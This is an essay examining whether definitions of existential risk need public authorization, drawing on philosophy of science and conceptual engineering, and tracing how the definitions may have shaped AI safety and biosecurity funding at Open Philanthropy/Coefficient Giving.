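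Expressing values needs no authorization. Novelists, preachers and newspaper columnists do it all the time, and requiring them to get majority approval first would not serve democracy. Legitimacy justifies an exercise of power over others, so the question doesn't arise where nobody exercises any. If Bostrom had never published his 2002 paper, it would have expressed the same values, but nobody could have complained that they had no vote on it. If an author's values are mistaken, narrow or hidden, readers still have good reason to criticize the definition or demand that the author state those values openly.

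Definitions can also shift resources. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* gives the example of a pollution study that could cover dioxins alone or the whole class of chlorine compounds they belong to, which number in the thousands. The choice matters a great deal to the chemical industry. It illustrates what philosophers call ontic risk, the risk of bad consequences from where a category's boundary is drawn. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed site of an American nuclear waste store, analysts spent billions of dollars assessing permanent disposal, although many people thought it would have been more useful to assess temporary storage while the country debated a permanent solution.

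But people often influence where money goes without being obliged to give anyone a vote. A campaigner, for example, can persuade donors to fund malaria research instead of a museum. Critics who object that defining a risk redirects resources therefore have to explain why the people affected are entitled to a say over those resources. This is easy for public money, since citizens have a claim on how their government spends it. But that claim is against the government, and an elected legislature that follows a scholar's priorities is at least answerable to voters for doing so. For private donations, critics need a more contentious premise, perhaps that donors who try to shape humanity's future owe a say to everyone who will share it. In both cases, critics also need evidence that the definition changed where the money went.

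A dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, is closer to an exercise of power. Chester was a largely poor, African American city with two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several toxic waste sites. When a company proposed a soil decontamination plant there, the state's environmental agency planned to assess only the extra health risk from that plant. Community representatives objected that residents already bore more than their share of pollution, and the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study the city's cumulative risk. If the state's assessment led to approval of the plant, residents would breathe its emissions whether or not they accepted the state's definition of the risk.

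To make a similar case about existential risk, critics have to show that the definition changes what happens to people who never accepted it and have no practical way to avoid or contest the result. Showing that the definition persuades readers isn't enough, because by that standard every influential book would be an abuse of power. Critics also have to explain why only giving everyone an equal say could justify this power. An emergency doctor decides which patient to treat first, and we accept that mainly because of the doctor's training. Critics can reply that no training qualifies anyone to decide for everybody else which futures are worth having. Some moral philosophers would dispute that, but the reply is far stronger when applied to Bostrom's concept of technological maturity than to the physics of asteroid impacts.

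The critics' case is easiest to make when a public authority defines the risk. When a legislature writes a definition into law, as the US Congress did with "global catastrophic risk", it acts in the name of the people it governs, and they can reasonably ask what gives it the right to do so. Scholars who publish a definition in a paper don't exercise a legislature's authority.

### Is every definition political, then?

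If every value-laden definition is political, the label still excludes terms that describe without evaluating, such as "triangle" and "temperature", which Risjord and colleagues mention. But it may not distinguish one definition of risk from another. Fischhoff thought that any definition of risk was inherently controversial, and Fischhoff and Kadvany (2011), in *Defining risk*, concluded that "how risk is measured depends on what we value". An insurer's definition of risk would then be political too, and critics could not use the word alone to explain why Bostrom's needs public approval and the insurer's does not. The label would still be useful as a warning. Fischhoff hoped that people who recognized the values in technical terms would ask sharper questions about whose interests an analysis serves.

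The objection fails against the other meanings, because they depend on how people use a definition as well as on what it contains. Deaths per ton expresses the same values in a student's notebook as in a federal safety rule. Writing it in a notebook moves no money and endangers no miners, but an agency that used it to decide which mines to inspect could shift money and put miners in danger.

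## Is proposing a definition different from setting policy?

Defenders of the scholars who defined existential risk can accept that the definitions express values and still deny that anybody had to authorize them. Bostrom's 2002 definition stipulated how he would use the term and bound nobody else. People can claim a say in a tax, a safety rule or a research budget because, unlike a definition in a journal, it applies to them whether or not they accept the reasoning behind it.

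The history of the term supports this reply. Writers of rival definitions, including Cotton-Barratt and Ord and the Future of Life Institute, didn't need Bostrom's permission. If definitions had required approval in 2002, the rival definitions would presumably have required it too, and so would the critics' own terms, such as "techno-utopian approach", a value-laden term that two scholars coined without a vote.

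In *The New Philosopher-Kings*, the philosopher Nicholas Smyth distinguishes adding a concept to the language from revising or removing one that people already use, a distinction that mostly favours the defenders. He argues that people have a right to have their existing concepts changed only by someone with the authority to do it, and that this right is stronger for concepts they use to understand themselves. Anyone who wanted to change the meaning of "gay", for example, would have to show that most gay people had strong reasons to endorse the change. But when the philosopher Kate Manne coined "himpathy" for disproportionate sympathy towards powerful men, she did not alter a concept that anyone relied on, so she did not have to meet this burden.

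"Existential risk", like "himpathy", was a new label for a new grouping, but its definitions also use older words. Ord's shorthand use of "humanity", for instance, could cover successors of another species. Many people care about being human, so proposing to stretch the word that far comes closer to revising a concept they live by. This does little harm in a book that explains the shorthand, but if the stretched meaning replaced the ordinary one, Smyth's demand for authority would apply. He would require only that most reflective, well-informed people would have strong reasons to endorse the change, not that anyone vote on it. He thinks extending "marriage" to same-sex couples meets that standard, although many married people objected.

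Smyth's distinction exempts new concepts from a burden that falls on revisions to concepts already in use, which awkwardly favors whoever defines a term first. "Existential risk" is no longer new, so a critic who wants to narrow it to extinction now bears that burden, though it is light because few people define themselves by the term.

### Using a value-laden term without endorsing it

Defenders can also use a distinction that the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel drew in *The Structure of Science* (1961). "Characterizing" judgments estimate how far something fits a recognized type, while "appraising" judgments approve or disapprove of it. A physiologist who calls an animal anaemic because it has too few red blood cells is characterizing it, even though the normal number is slightly vague. If she adds that anaemia is bad, she is appraising. She can characterize the animal without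 appraising its condition, but she cannot consistently disapprove of its anaemia unless she has independent grounds for calling it anaemic.

Similarly, someone who would welcome an end to technological progress can apply Bostrom's typology correctly. She can hope for a permanent plateau and still, like Bostrom, classify it as a failure to reach technological maturity.

Nagel conceded that words such as "cruel" and "mercenary" usually both describe and appraise, and "catastrophe" surely does too. He thought researchers could always separate the two judgments in principle, though the rewording might be too clumsy for everyday use. One way to separate them is to state a finding as a conditional. Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, gives the example of an economist who asks people which class they belong to and finds a strong correlation between class and lifetime saving. She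 should report that the correlation holds if class means self-identification. A colleague who defines class by occupation is then less likely to borrow her result by mistake, and may test whether it holds under his own definition.

Ord's one-in-six estimate could also begin with an "if" clause giving his definition of "existential catastrophe". The journalists who reported it as the chance of extinction in effect left out that clause.

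Holroyd and the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, whose 2017 book on the science of wellbeing he discusses, agree that conditionals make values visible without removing them. Researchers still need values to decide which definition to put after the "if", since no evidence could show that self-identification is the right measure of class. Alexandrova also warns against "imposition", where the values in a piece of research affect people who have reason to reject them. Holroyd would avoid this by using an inclusive and accountable procedure to decide which conditionals researchers pursue. That would involve the public at the stage the defenders want to keep free.

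Nagel's distinction also requires something definite to characterize, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave "value" open. A researcher could report that a certain event would destroy 95 percent of the future's expected value for someone who cares only about total wellbeing, but 10 percent for someone who cares mainly about equality. Both statements could be true, and a reader could accept them without sharing either outlook. If the researcher reports only the first figure and omits the condition, she has chosen for her readers which outlook to apply.

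### Would inquiry suffer if concepts needed permission?

*The Republic of Science* (1962), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is a classic defence of scientists' freedom to choose their own problems. Polanyi asked how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. Dividing the pieces among helpers who work alone would fail, because few of one person's pieces would fit together. The helpers should work in sight of one another, so that whenever one places a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If a single authority directed every move, the group would achieve no more than that one person could. Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring scientific progress "virtually to a standstill".

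Researchers sometimes propose new concepts in response to one another. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote their definition because Bostrom's dealt badly with the case of a dictatorship that might eventually end. A public assembly asked to approve Bostrom's wording in 2002 would have had to judge it before anyone had published that objection. People often discover what is wrong with a definition only by using it, which is a strong reason not to require consent beforehand.

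According to Hartl's *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Polanyi believed that if the state took control of science, freedom would collapse throughout society. That fear is more plausible when a state dictates scientific conclusions than when it decides which research to fund, as democracies do every year.

The jigsaw analogy fits some questions about existential risk better than others. A puzzle has a picture, and helpers who disagree about where a piece goes can try it. Polanyi likewise described science as the joint discovery of "a hidden system of things". Astronomers who disagree about an asteroid's orbit can make more observations, but they can't observe whether a fair, static future would be a catastrophe. Polanyi also trusted scientists to judge one another because their areas of competence overlap, forming chains from astronomy to medicine, but no such chain leads to expertise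 in which futures are worth having.

Polanyi's republic of science also has gatekeepers. He wrote that scientific opinion controls university posts, journals, textbooks and research grants, and he approved of this because it keeps out cranks. In 1947, the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that, if correct, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but they didn't believe the results or think the work worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring it. Still, the case shows that a scholar can be free to publish a rival view without getting a hearing for it. This matters more for definitions, because no later experiment will show that a neglected definition of a good future was right.

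Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, would give the public a larger part. *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the imaginary procedure behind his ideal of "well-ordered science", which comes from his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. People with different preferences learn about the possibilities and revise their wishes out of respect for one another. They decide which issues to address and how much weight each deserves. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success, a disinterested arbitrator draws up possible research agendas, and the participants vote for the one that best reflects the community's wishes. Science is well ordered if actual policy matches what the participants would have decided, even if no such meetings take place.

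Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science*, objects that nobody can know what the imaginary participants would choose, so their choice cannot serve as a benchmark. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013) argues that neither the traditional arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own reasons support adopting the ideal. Both objections count against treating an imagined vote as authorization. A scholar could always claim that well-informed citizens would have approved her definition.

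Kitcher and Polanyi are closer on definitions than they first appear. Longino writes in *Science and the Common Good* that Kitcher's 2001 book puts the agenda and applications of science under public control, "but not methods". A definition of existential risk can be part of the agenda, the methods or the applications. When Greaves uses one to examine a philosophical argument, it is part of her method, so Kitcher would not put it under public control. When a public research council invites proposals on "existential risks", the definition helps to set the agenda, and when a ministry uses it to rank threats, that is an application.

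Polanyi and Kitcher disagree mainly about how to allocate research money. Polanyi wanted scientific opinion to guide grants, whether the funds were public or private. Scientists are best placed to judge which of two pandemic studies is sounder, but not how much preventing a pandemic matters compared with preventing a technological plateau. Kitcher, who argues for involving citizens, has the stronger case on that second question.

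### Who should be able to change a society's concepts?

Philosophers call the work of assessing, designing and revising concepts, rather than only analysing existing ones, "conceptual engineering". Many of them see getting people to use the improved concepts as a practical problem. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, reply that this ought to be difficult in a liberal democracy.

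Queloz and Bieber have a liberal argument and a democratic one. The liberal argument starts from the fact that people can make concepts worse as well as better. An institution that could get people to adopt any good concept could also get them to adopt a bad one. Queloz and Bieber follow the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought that history justifies expecting the powerful to abuse their power unless something prevents them. A society should therefore limit and disperse control over its concepts, even if the first people to hold that control would use it well.

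One of their examples comes from Victor Klemperer, who chronicled the language of Nazi Germany. After the war, he noticed that well-meaning young people still slipped into Nazi ways of thinking whenever someone mentioned heroism. For twelve years, newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks had used the word only for soldiers and military daring, so the regime had not needed to issue a definition.

The democratic argument is that democracy requires the consent of the governed, and people use concepts, above all the concept of legitimacy, to decide whether to give it. Anyone who controlled those concepts could design them so that people always consented to the government. Queloz and Bieber write that "engineered consent is not real consent", because it would be a product of power and could no longer limit that power.

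Electing the engineers wouldn't solve this problem. Queloz and Bieber imagine a democracy with a powerful Ministry of Conceptual Engineering. Even if elected representatives chose the concepts and the ministry only enforced them, voters at the next election would be using the concepts it had enforced. Each round of enforcement would make later votes less independent of the people already in power.

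Queloz and Bieber make an exception for professions that need shared terms. Doctors have to mean the same thing by a diagnosis, so the World Health Organization publishes and regularly revises an international classification of diseases. Lawyers within a jurisdiction also need common terms. Queloz and Bieber accept central control in such cases, but they think it should stay within its domain and be exercised openly by people who are accountable, for instance because others can vote them out. Elsewhere, their arguments give reasons against increasing control, but these reasons become weaker as the control becomes weaker, and other reasons can outweigh them.

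All this counts heavily against requiring public approval for definitions. If a public body had to approve a definition of existential risk before anyone could use it, that body would need the power to stop people from using other definitions. If it approved one that left out nuclear arsenals, campaigners who called the arsenals an existential risk would be breaking the rules, and governments with nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to keep those rules in place. A requirement meant to make the definition democratic would then give officials control over a term that citizens need to criticize them.

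A legislature can vote on a definition without requiring everyone to use it. The US Congress, for example, defined "global catastrophic risk" in a statute, but everyone remained free to use the phrase differently outside it. Queloz and Bieber object to the power to enforce concepts across society, but accept that people and institutions may recommend them.

The same reasoning applies to private power. Queloz and Bieber say that the danger could come from a private actor such as a corporation. If a small circle of scholars and donors could get universities, journals and governments to adopt any definition it liked, it would have much of the imaginary ministry's power, and nobody could vote it out. Bostrom's many citations don't show that he had such power, since he couldn't stop anyone from replacing his wording.

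Existential risk researchers might claim the exception for professions, since they need shared terms to compare their estimates. A journal could reasonably ask contributors to use "extinction risk" in one sense. But a definition of humanity's potential is harder to keep within a professional domain, because it concerns which futures everybody should want to protect.

The philosopher Christian Nimtz replied in 2024 that Queloz and Bieber overstate the danger because they consider only control from the top. He thinks reformers can instead change how people speak through social norms, which are rules people follow because those they look to for guidance do so and expect others to do the same. The reformers first find a group whose usage others respect and persuade it to adopt the new meaning. They then persuade everyone else that this group is worth following and has good reasons for its choice.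 Since every step relies on persuasion, Nimtz considers the risk to democracy tolerable.

Nimtz also describes a "dark" version of the method, in which a group of like-minded people declare themselves the authority on a word and threaten to publicly disgrace anyone who disobeys. He thinks this might often work better than persuasion, but that it violates liberal and democratic standards.

Nimtz is right that one dangerous method doesn't make every method dangerous. But this weakens Queloz and Bieber's position less than he suggests, because they were mainly attacking the power to secure quick uptake of any concept, which people who rely on persuasion don't have. His two versions still raise a useful question about existential risk, which is whether researchers adopted the standard definitions because they respected the reasons given for them or because disagreeing carried penalties. The long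 public argument over the wording suggests that they were responding to reasons. Cremer and Kemp's report that senior scholars tried to prevent their paper's publication suggests that penalties may sometimes have played a part.

### Why accept somebody else's concept?

Even if nobody forces us to use a concept, we can ask why we should. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) asks what reason people have to let a newly designed concept guide their thoughts and actions, which he calls the "authority problem." He borrows an example from the philosopher Adrian Moore. An ethnographer can understand what the Sabbath is and what it requires without observing it. Likewise, a reader can learn to tell existential catastrophes from lesser ones without letting the distinction decide which charities she supports.

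Queloz thinks that greater precision is seldom enough to give people a reason to adopt a concept. Some philosophers have tried to sharpen the concept of a person to make ethical reasoning more systematic. Queloz argues that if the sharper concept permitted infanticide in some cases, its neatness would hardly persuade anyone to act on it. People have reason to adopt a concept if it serves concerns they already have, and nobody can change those concerns just by redefining a word.

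By this standard, the extinction-only definition does well, because almost everyone already cares about human survival. Bostrom's technological maturity does well mainly among people who already hope for a posthuman future. Greaves's 90 percent threshold makes the concept of existential catastrophe more exact, which helps researchers, but it won't make anyone else care about events they didn't care about before.

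A definition may still lead people to extend their concern about one thing to another. Someone who dreads nuclear annihilation may read that a permanent plateau is also an "existential catastrophe" and begin to dread that too, without asking herself whether she minds it. This isn't coercion, since an attentive reader can resist it, but it is a reason to doubt that a definition is harmless just because people are free to ignore it.

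Smyth notes that Queloz is asking which concepts we have reason to use, not who has the authority to change them. The two questions can have different answers. For example, a parliament could legitimately require civil servants to use a definition without giving citizens any reason to use it in their own thinking.

How people spread a concept matters too. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, objects to conceptual engineers who use assumptions about how people's minds work to try to improve their thinking without consulting them. This includes steering what people notice as well as what they believe. She compares it to a doctor who wants a patient to agree to an operation and deliberately mentions the 99 percent chance of survival instead of the 1 percent chance of death. The doctor could have recommended the operation openly and explained why. Since she didn't,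 the patient could reasonably feel that she had taken too much control of the decision.

Kitsik does not object to philosophers who offer a concept with their reasons and leave readers free to refuse it, as Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all did when they argued for their definitions in print. Kitsik would object to a publicity campaign that chose the word "existential" to frighten people into paying attention without saying what else the term covered. Kitsik also has doubts about Nimtz's method, because people who merely follow a respected group may never have heard the case for the concept itself. Nimtz answers that they have still heard reasons to trust the group.

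Kitsik, like Queloz and Bieber, thinks this counts against a practice without ruling it out. She admits that nobody could persuade a whole population to adopt a new concept by arguing with each person. In a later paper, *Epistemic Environmentalism and Autonomy*, she recommends rational discussion with broad participation as a way to improve shared language while respecting people's right to govern their own beliefs.

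### The philosopher, the adviser and the official

Suppose a government plans to spend $100 million on reducing existential risk, and two programmes compete for the money. One would detect engineered pathogens early. The other would support long-term technological progress, to make a permanent plateau less likely. Preventing a plateau is a reason to fund the second programme under Bostrom's typology, but not under the extinction-only definition. A government using Bostrom's typology might even choose the second programme over the first.

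A philosopher who publishes the typology hasn't spent any of the money. People can reject her definition, ignore it or write a better one. She owes her readers good arguments and honesty about her values, but she doesn't need their votes. This remains true if she hopes to change policy, as many political philosophers do, because wanting influence doesn't give her power over anyone.

The defenders' reply is weaker for an adviser who uses the typology to recommend the second programme. She can't spend the money either, and the minister may refuse. But the minister relies on her expertise and may not know that another definition would reverse the ranking. If she presents her ranking as a scientific finding, she makes a value choice for the minister and conceals it. She can easily avoid this by applying Nagel's distinction and saying that the second programme is better if a permanent plateau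 counts as an existential catastrophe, and that the first is better if only extinction does.

An official who writes the typology into the programme's rules can't reply, as the defenders do, that she has merely proposed a way of using a word. Applicants can't substitute their own definition and still collect the grant, and taxpayers can't withhold their share of the cost. She may, however, be able to point to an election or a law that justifies her decision.

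Keeping the roles separate can also let everyone avoid responsibility. The philosopher says she only suggested a definition, the adviser says she used the standard one, and the official says she followed expert advice. The money then goes to preventing a plateau, although nobody considered whether a plateau was as bad as extinction. The official is answerable for the decision, but she can't choose between definitions if she has heard of only one. The distinction between concept and policy protects the public only if somebody tells her she has a choice, and the adviser is usually best placed to do so.

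The distinction is harder to apply when the person who proposes a definition also advises on policy. A philosopher who bases her advice to a minister on her own definition has the advantage of knowing its assumptions better than anyone. But she also has a reputation invested in it, and the minister loses the check that an independent adviser would have provided. Her freedom to define terms as she likes in a paper doesn't extend to her recommendations, even if she uses the same words in both. She could reduce the problem by asking a colleague who rejects the definition to comment on her advice.

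If an adviser joins the ministry, drafts the programme's definition and then approves it herself, proposing the definition and setting policy become the same act, because nobody else is left to refuse the proposal.

The reply is also weaker when a philosopher who has defined a term reviews papers for journals or sits on a committee that awards research grants, even if the government isn't involved. If she rejects work because it uses a rival definition, its authors remain legally free to publish, but they may have nowhere to do so and no money to continue. Polanyi accepted gatekeeping because somebody has to judge whether research is sound, but a reviewer can do that without requiring authors to share her view of which futures matter. If a few like-minded people controlled most of the field's journals, jobs and grants, they would come close to having the private power over concepts that Queloz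 and Bieber warn about.

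## Do definitions of existential risk steer attention and funding?

People can shape a decision without taking part in it by influencing which options the decision-makers consider. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. If a scholar's definition determined which dangers a foundation or ministry looked at, she would have more power than most authors, although she couldn't force anyone to act.

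The idea owes much to the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. His book *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) described politics as a struggle over which issues to argue about, because a society can argue about only a few at a time. According to *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook chapter on the book, this "conflict of conflicts" was its major contribution. Schattschneider also thought that the weaker side in a private quarrel gains by drawing in bystanders, while the stronger side prefers to keep them out. Cremer and Kemp's call for ordinary citizens to have a say fits that pattern.

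Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz took the idea further in "Two Faces of Power" (1962), arguing that some people are powerful because they keep awkward issues from ever reaching a decision. They were replying to researchers who had measured power by who got their way in open decisions. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects nobody to back him. The minutes record no vote against him and no disagreement.

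It is hard to prove that a definition of existential risk set an agenda. An issue may be missing from an agenda because somebody kept it off, or because nobody cared about it. Critics need to find a decision that would have gone differently under another definition.

### From a definition to a ranking

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom moves quickly from defining existential risk to ranking causes. He recommends a rule of thumb called "maxipok", under which people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The definition of existential catastrophe therefore determines what people who follow the rule should try to prevent. In an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom had argued that total utilitarians who are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three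 and four".

But the definition doesn't imply the ranking without further premises. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, quotes Bostrom's definition and then argues against maxipok. Their Forethought summary, *Against Maxipok*, traces the rule to an assumption that most possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as they could be.

An example with invented numbers shows why that assumption matters. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100 and an existential catastrophe is worth 0. Humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the futures in which it does are worth 50 on average, so the expected value is 40. Project A raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 81 percent, and the expected value to 40.5. Project B leaves the chance at 80 percent but improves the institutions that humanity will later be unable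 to change. This raises the average worth of the surviving futures to 60, and the expected value to 48. Under maxipok, Project A is the better choice, although Project B adds 16 times as much expected value. If nearly all the surviving futures were already worth close to 100, Project B could improve them very little, and maxipok would be a good guide.

A defender of maxipok could answer that getting stuck with a future worth 50, when 100 was possible, is a drastic loss of potential. Project B would then prevent existential catastrophes too, and the rule might favour it. So for anyone who follows maxipok, a small change in the definition can reverse the ranking. The definition matters much less to people who compare expected values directly, because they can count the benefits of Project B whatever they call them.

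Bostrom also ranked the existential risks themselves. He argued that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so most of the danger in the foreseeable future must come from human activity, particularly new technology. This argument depends on evidence about asteroids, volcanoes and inventions, so someone who cared only about extinction could accept all of it.

### From a ranking to a grant

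Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, has published enough of its early reasoning for readers to check whether Bostrom's definition influenced it. The organization grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to The Next Web.

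Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) is a short investigation of whether to enter the field. Staff spoke with two specialists, one of whom, Carl Shulman, worked at Bostrom's institute. They also read Bostrom's 2013 paper and quoted it at length. Their notes set out the extinction-only definition, Bostrom's broader one and several meanings of "global catastrophic risk". They then wrote their own definition, under which they would consider any risk that could worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory, from "a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of global standards of living" to extinction. That definition doesn't mention technological maturity or require the loss to be permanent.

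GiveWell's staff used the category of global catastrophic risk (GCR) to sort causes. In *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, compared candidate causes by importance, neglect by other funders, and the chance of making progress. He set antibiotic resistance aside partly because humanity had survived without antibiotics until about 1940, so losing them was unlikely to threaten civilization. He noted that many AI researchers thought accidents and AI-enabled crime deserved attention. This raised his interest in AI, "though not by much, since I don't see those issues as GCRs".

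That remark is the clearest sign of agenda-setting in these documents. Berger gave less weight to two present or near-term harms because they fell outside his category. Under a definition that included every serious harm from new technology, he would have had to consider them on their merits. But the funder was using its own category, and even Bostrom's definition would have excluded most accidents and crimes.

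A year later, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* put biosecurity first, followed by research on AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. The staff asked how likely each danger was to cause "a massive global disruption to civilization", and whether useful preparation still lacked money. They had become more confident about AI after a Future of Life Institute conference, which led to an open letter from many experts and a $10 million commitment from Elon Musk. The letter showed that experts took the risk seriously, and this mattered more to the staff than the wording of any definition.

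Some of the grants led to careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted to prepare software engineers for work on AI safety. Their first course had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 scholars in each group and admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The students organized under the term "existential risk", and a shared term can help like-minded people find one another and approach a donor. But they didn't necessarily need Bostrom's exact definition, since they could have run the same course under the name "extinction risks".

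### How much money is involved?

Cremer and Kemp added up the grants Open Philanthropy had made up to 1 December 2021. They found over $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks in general, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for potential risks from AI. They noted that some of the AI grants were unrelated to existential risk.

Annual spending now exceeds those totals. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures:

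| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |

In August 2026 alone, the organization committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025 at about $400 million, on a broader count. That is more than 70 percent of the total for all the funders the bulletin lists, although many of the figures are guesses. The expected share for 2026 is about 56 percent, mainly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation plan to give hundreds of millions of dollars.

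Coefficient Giving's staff attribute the recent growth to faster progress in AI, forecasts that transformative systems will arrive sooner, and the prospect of new donors. Bostrom's definition can't explain this growth because it hasn't changed since 2013. But it could still have helped determine where the first grants went, and those grants built many of the organizations now expanding.

The funder's current wording is no closer to Bostrom's. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* uses "global catastrophic risk" for any threat of severe worldwide harm to people, whether or not the harm could be undone. Its example is a pandemic that collapses the world economy, which humanity could recover from. The fund pays for research fellowships, career changes and the effective altruism movement, among other things. The staff use the narrower term in *Coefficient Giving is seeking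 proposals for biosecurity*, a 2026 call for applications, where they warn that AI and biotechnology "may increase existential risk via multiple pathways". Applicants who read both pages would struggle to tell which definition, if any, determines what gets funded.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017, is closing and will be succeeded by the Transformative AI Fund. The organizers write in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that the two funds' scopes will overlap substantially but not exactly. Donors can apparently keep supporting many of the same projects under a label based on a technology rather than on what they value.

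### What would change under an extinction-only definition?

Critics and defenders agree most readily that extinction is worth preventing, so suppose every funder limited the category to events that could kill everyone. The table compares that rule with Open Philanthropy's broad 2014 definition. The probabilities come from that year's GiveWell post, and the judgments about extinction are approximate.

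| Area | Under the broad definition | Under extinction only |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control and permanent tyranny both count | Loss of control stays; tyranny drops out |
| Engineered pandemics | Count | Stay, if a pathogen could kill everyone |
| Natural pandemics | Count, if they could derail civilization | Mostly drop out |
| Nuclear war | Counts | Depends on whether anyone would survive the aftermath |
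| Climate change and geoengineering | Count | Mostly drop out, except for the most extreme scenarios |
| Asteroids | About a 1 in 100,000 chance of a global catastrophe this century | Almost nothing left to fund |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Under a 1 percent chance per century of major crop failure | Much less important, since most crop failures leave survivors |
| Geomagnetic storms | Count, if a blackout could last for years | Drop out |
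| Permanent technological plateau | Counts, if it slows the rise in living standards | Drops out |

Asteroids show how much a definition's threshold can matter. A US National Research Council report put the yearly chance of an impact large enough for a "possible global catastrophe" at 1 in 700,000. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about 140 times rarer, at 1 in 100 million. NASA had already found all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries.

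Yet the change would probably move less money than the number of affected rows suggests. In Cremer and Kemp's count, AI and biosecurity received $295 million of the $332 million, or 89 percent. Both areas would still qualify under an extinction-only definition, though some projects within them would not. Donors might stop funding work on AI-enabled dictatorship, for instance. They would also have less reason to fund preparation for influenza, which GiveWell's staff in 2014 considered the most serious biological threat. The 2026 call for proposals already concentrates on engineered threats.

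The choice between Bostrom's definition and the extinction-only one therefore seems to make little difference to the main priorities. Restricting the category to threats against humanity as a whole makes a larger difference, because it excludes malaria, which kills people every year without endangering the species. But Coefficient Giving also spends heavily outside the category, which a strict follower of maxipok would have trouble justifying. Its plans for 2026 include about $1 billion for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, roughly as much as it expects to spend on AI safety.

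### Did the funders already hold these values?

Donors may have supported existential risk research because they already cared about the long-term future, and then welcomed a definition that suited them. Cremer and Kemp themselves write that the techno-utopian outlook "appears to resonate with key funders", and that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, strongly echoes it in his essays. Berger told the journalist Ben Smith that the original interest in AI was a response to a low probability of a very big outcome (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). Someone can reason that way without having heard the term "existential risk".

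Karnofsky and Berger's disagreement in 2014 is also evidence against the definition having a strong effect. They used the same category and criteria, but Karnofsky thought AI was a much more promising cause than Berger did. Karnofsky believed the stakes justified early work even if it had only a small chance of helping. Berger leaned towards the majority of AI researchers, who doubted that powerful autonomous systems posed a substantial risk. He later changed his mind as AI advanced faster than he had expected. Neither their disagreement nor his change of mind was about what "catastrophe" meant.

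Still, what people read affects their values. Open Philanthropy's investigation quoted Bostrom's discussion of a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between those two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would end human history. That argument may well have influenced Open Philanthropy's staff. But Parfit published it in 1984, long before Bostrom coined the term "existential risk", so its influence is not evidence that Bostrom's definition mattered.

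Money can also influence which definitions survive. In 2014, Open Philanthropy's staff put the annual budget of Bostrom's institute at about $1.1 million. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given the institute more than $14 million in grants. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded the Cambridge centre. Such donors helped to employ people who went on using, teaching and revising Bostrom's 2002 definition, though they couldn't have caused him to write it. Scholars with a different idea of what humanity should protect might have found it harder to get a comparable start.

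On this evidence, donors' values and their estimates of the dangers explain the main grants better than the definition does. The definition probably had smaller effects. It gave people a name to organize under, and a category of this kind led at least one grantmaker to pay less attention to ordinary accidents and crime.

### Do stories about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Many critics worry more about public attention than about grants. They argue that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total.

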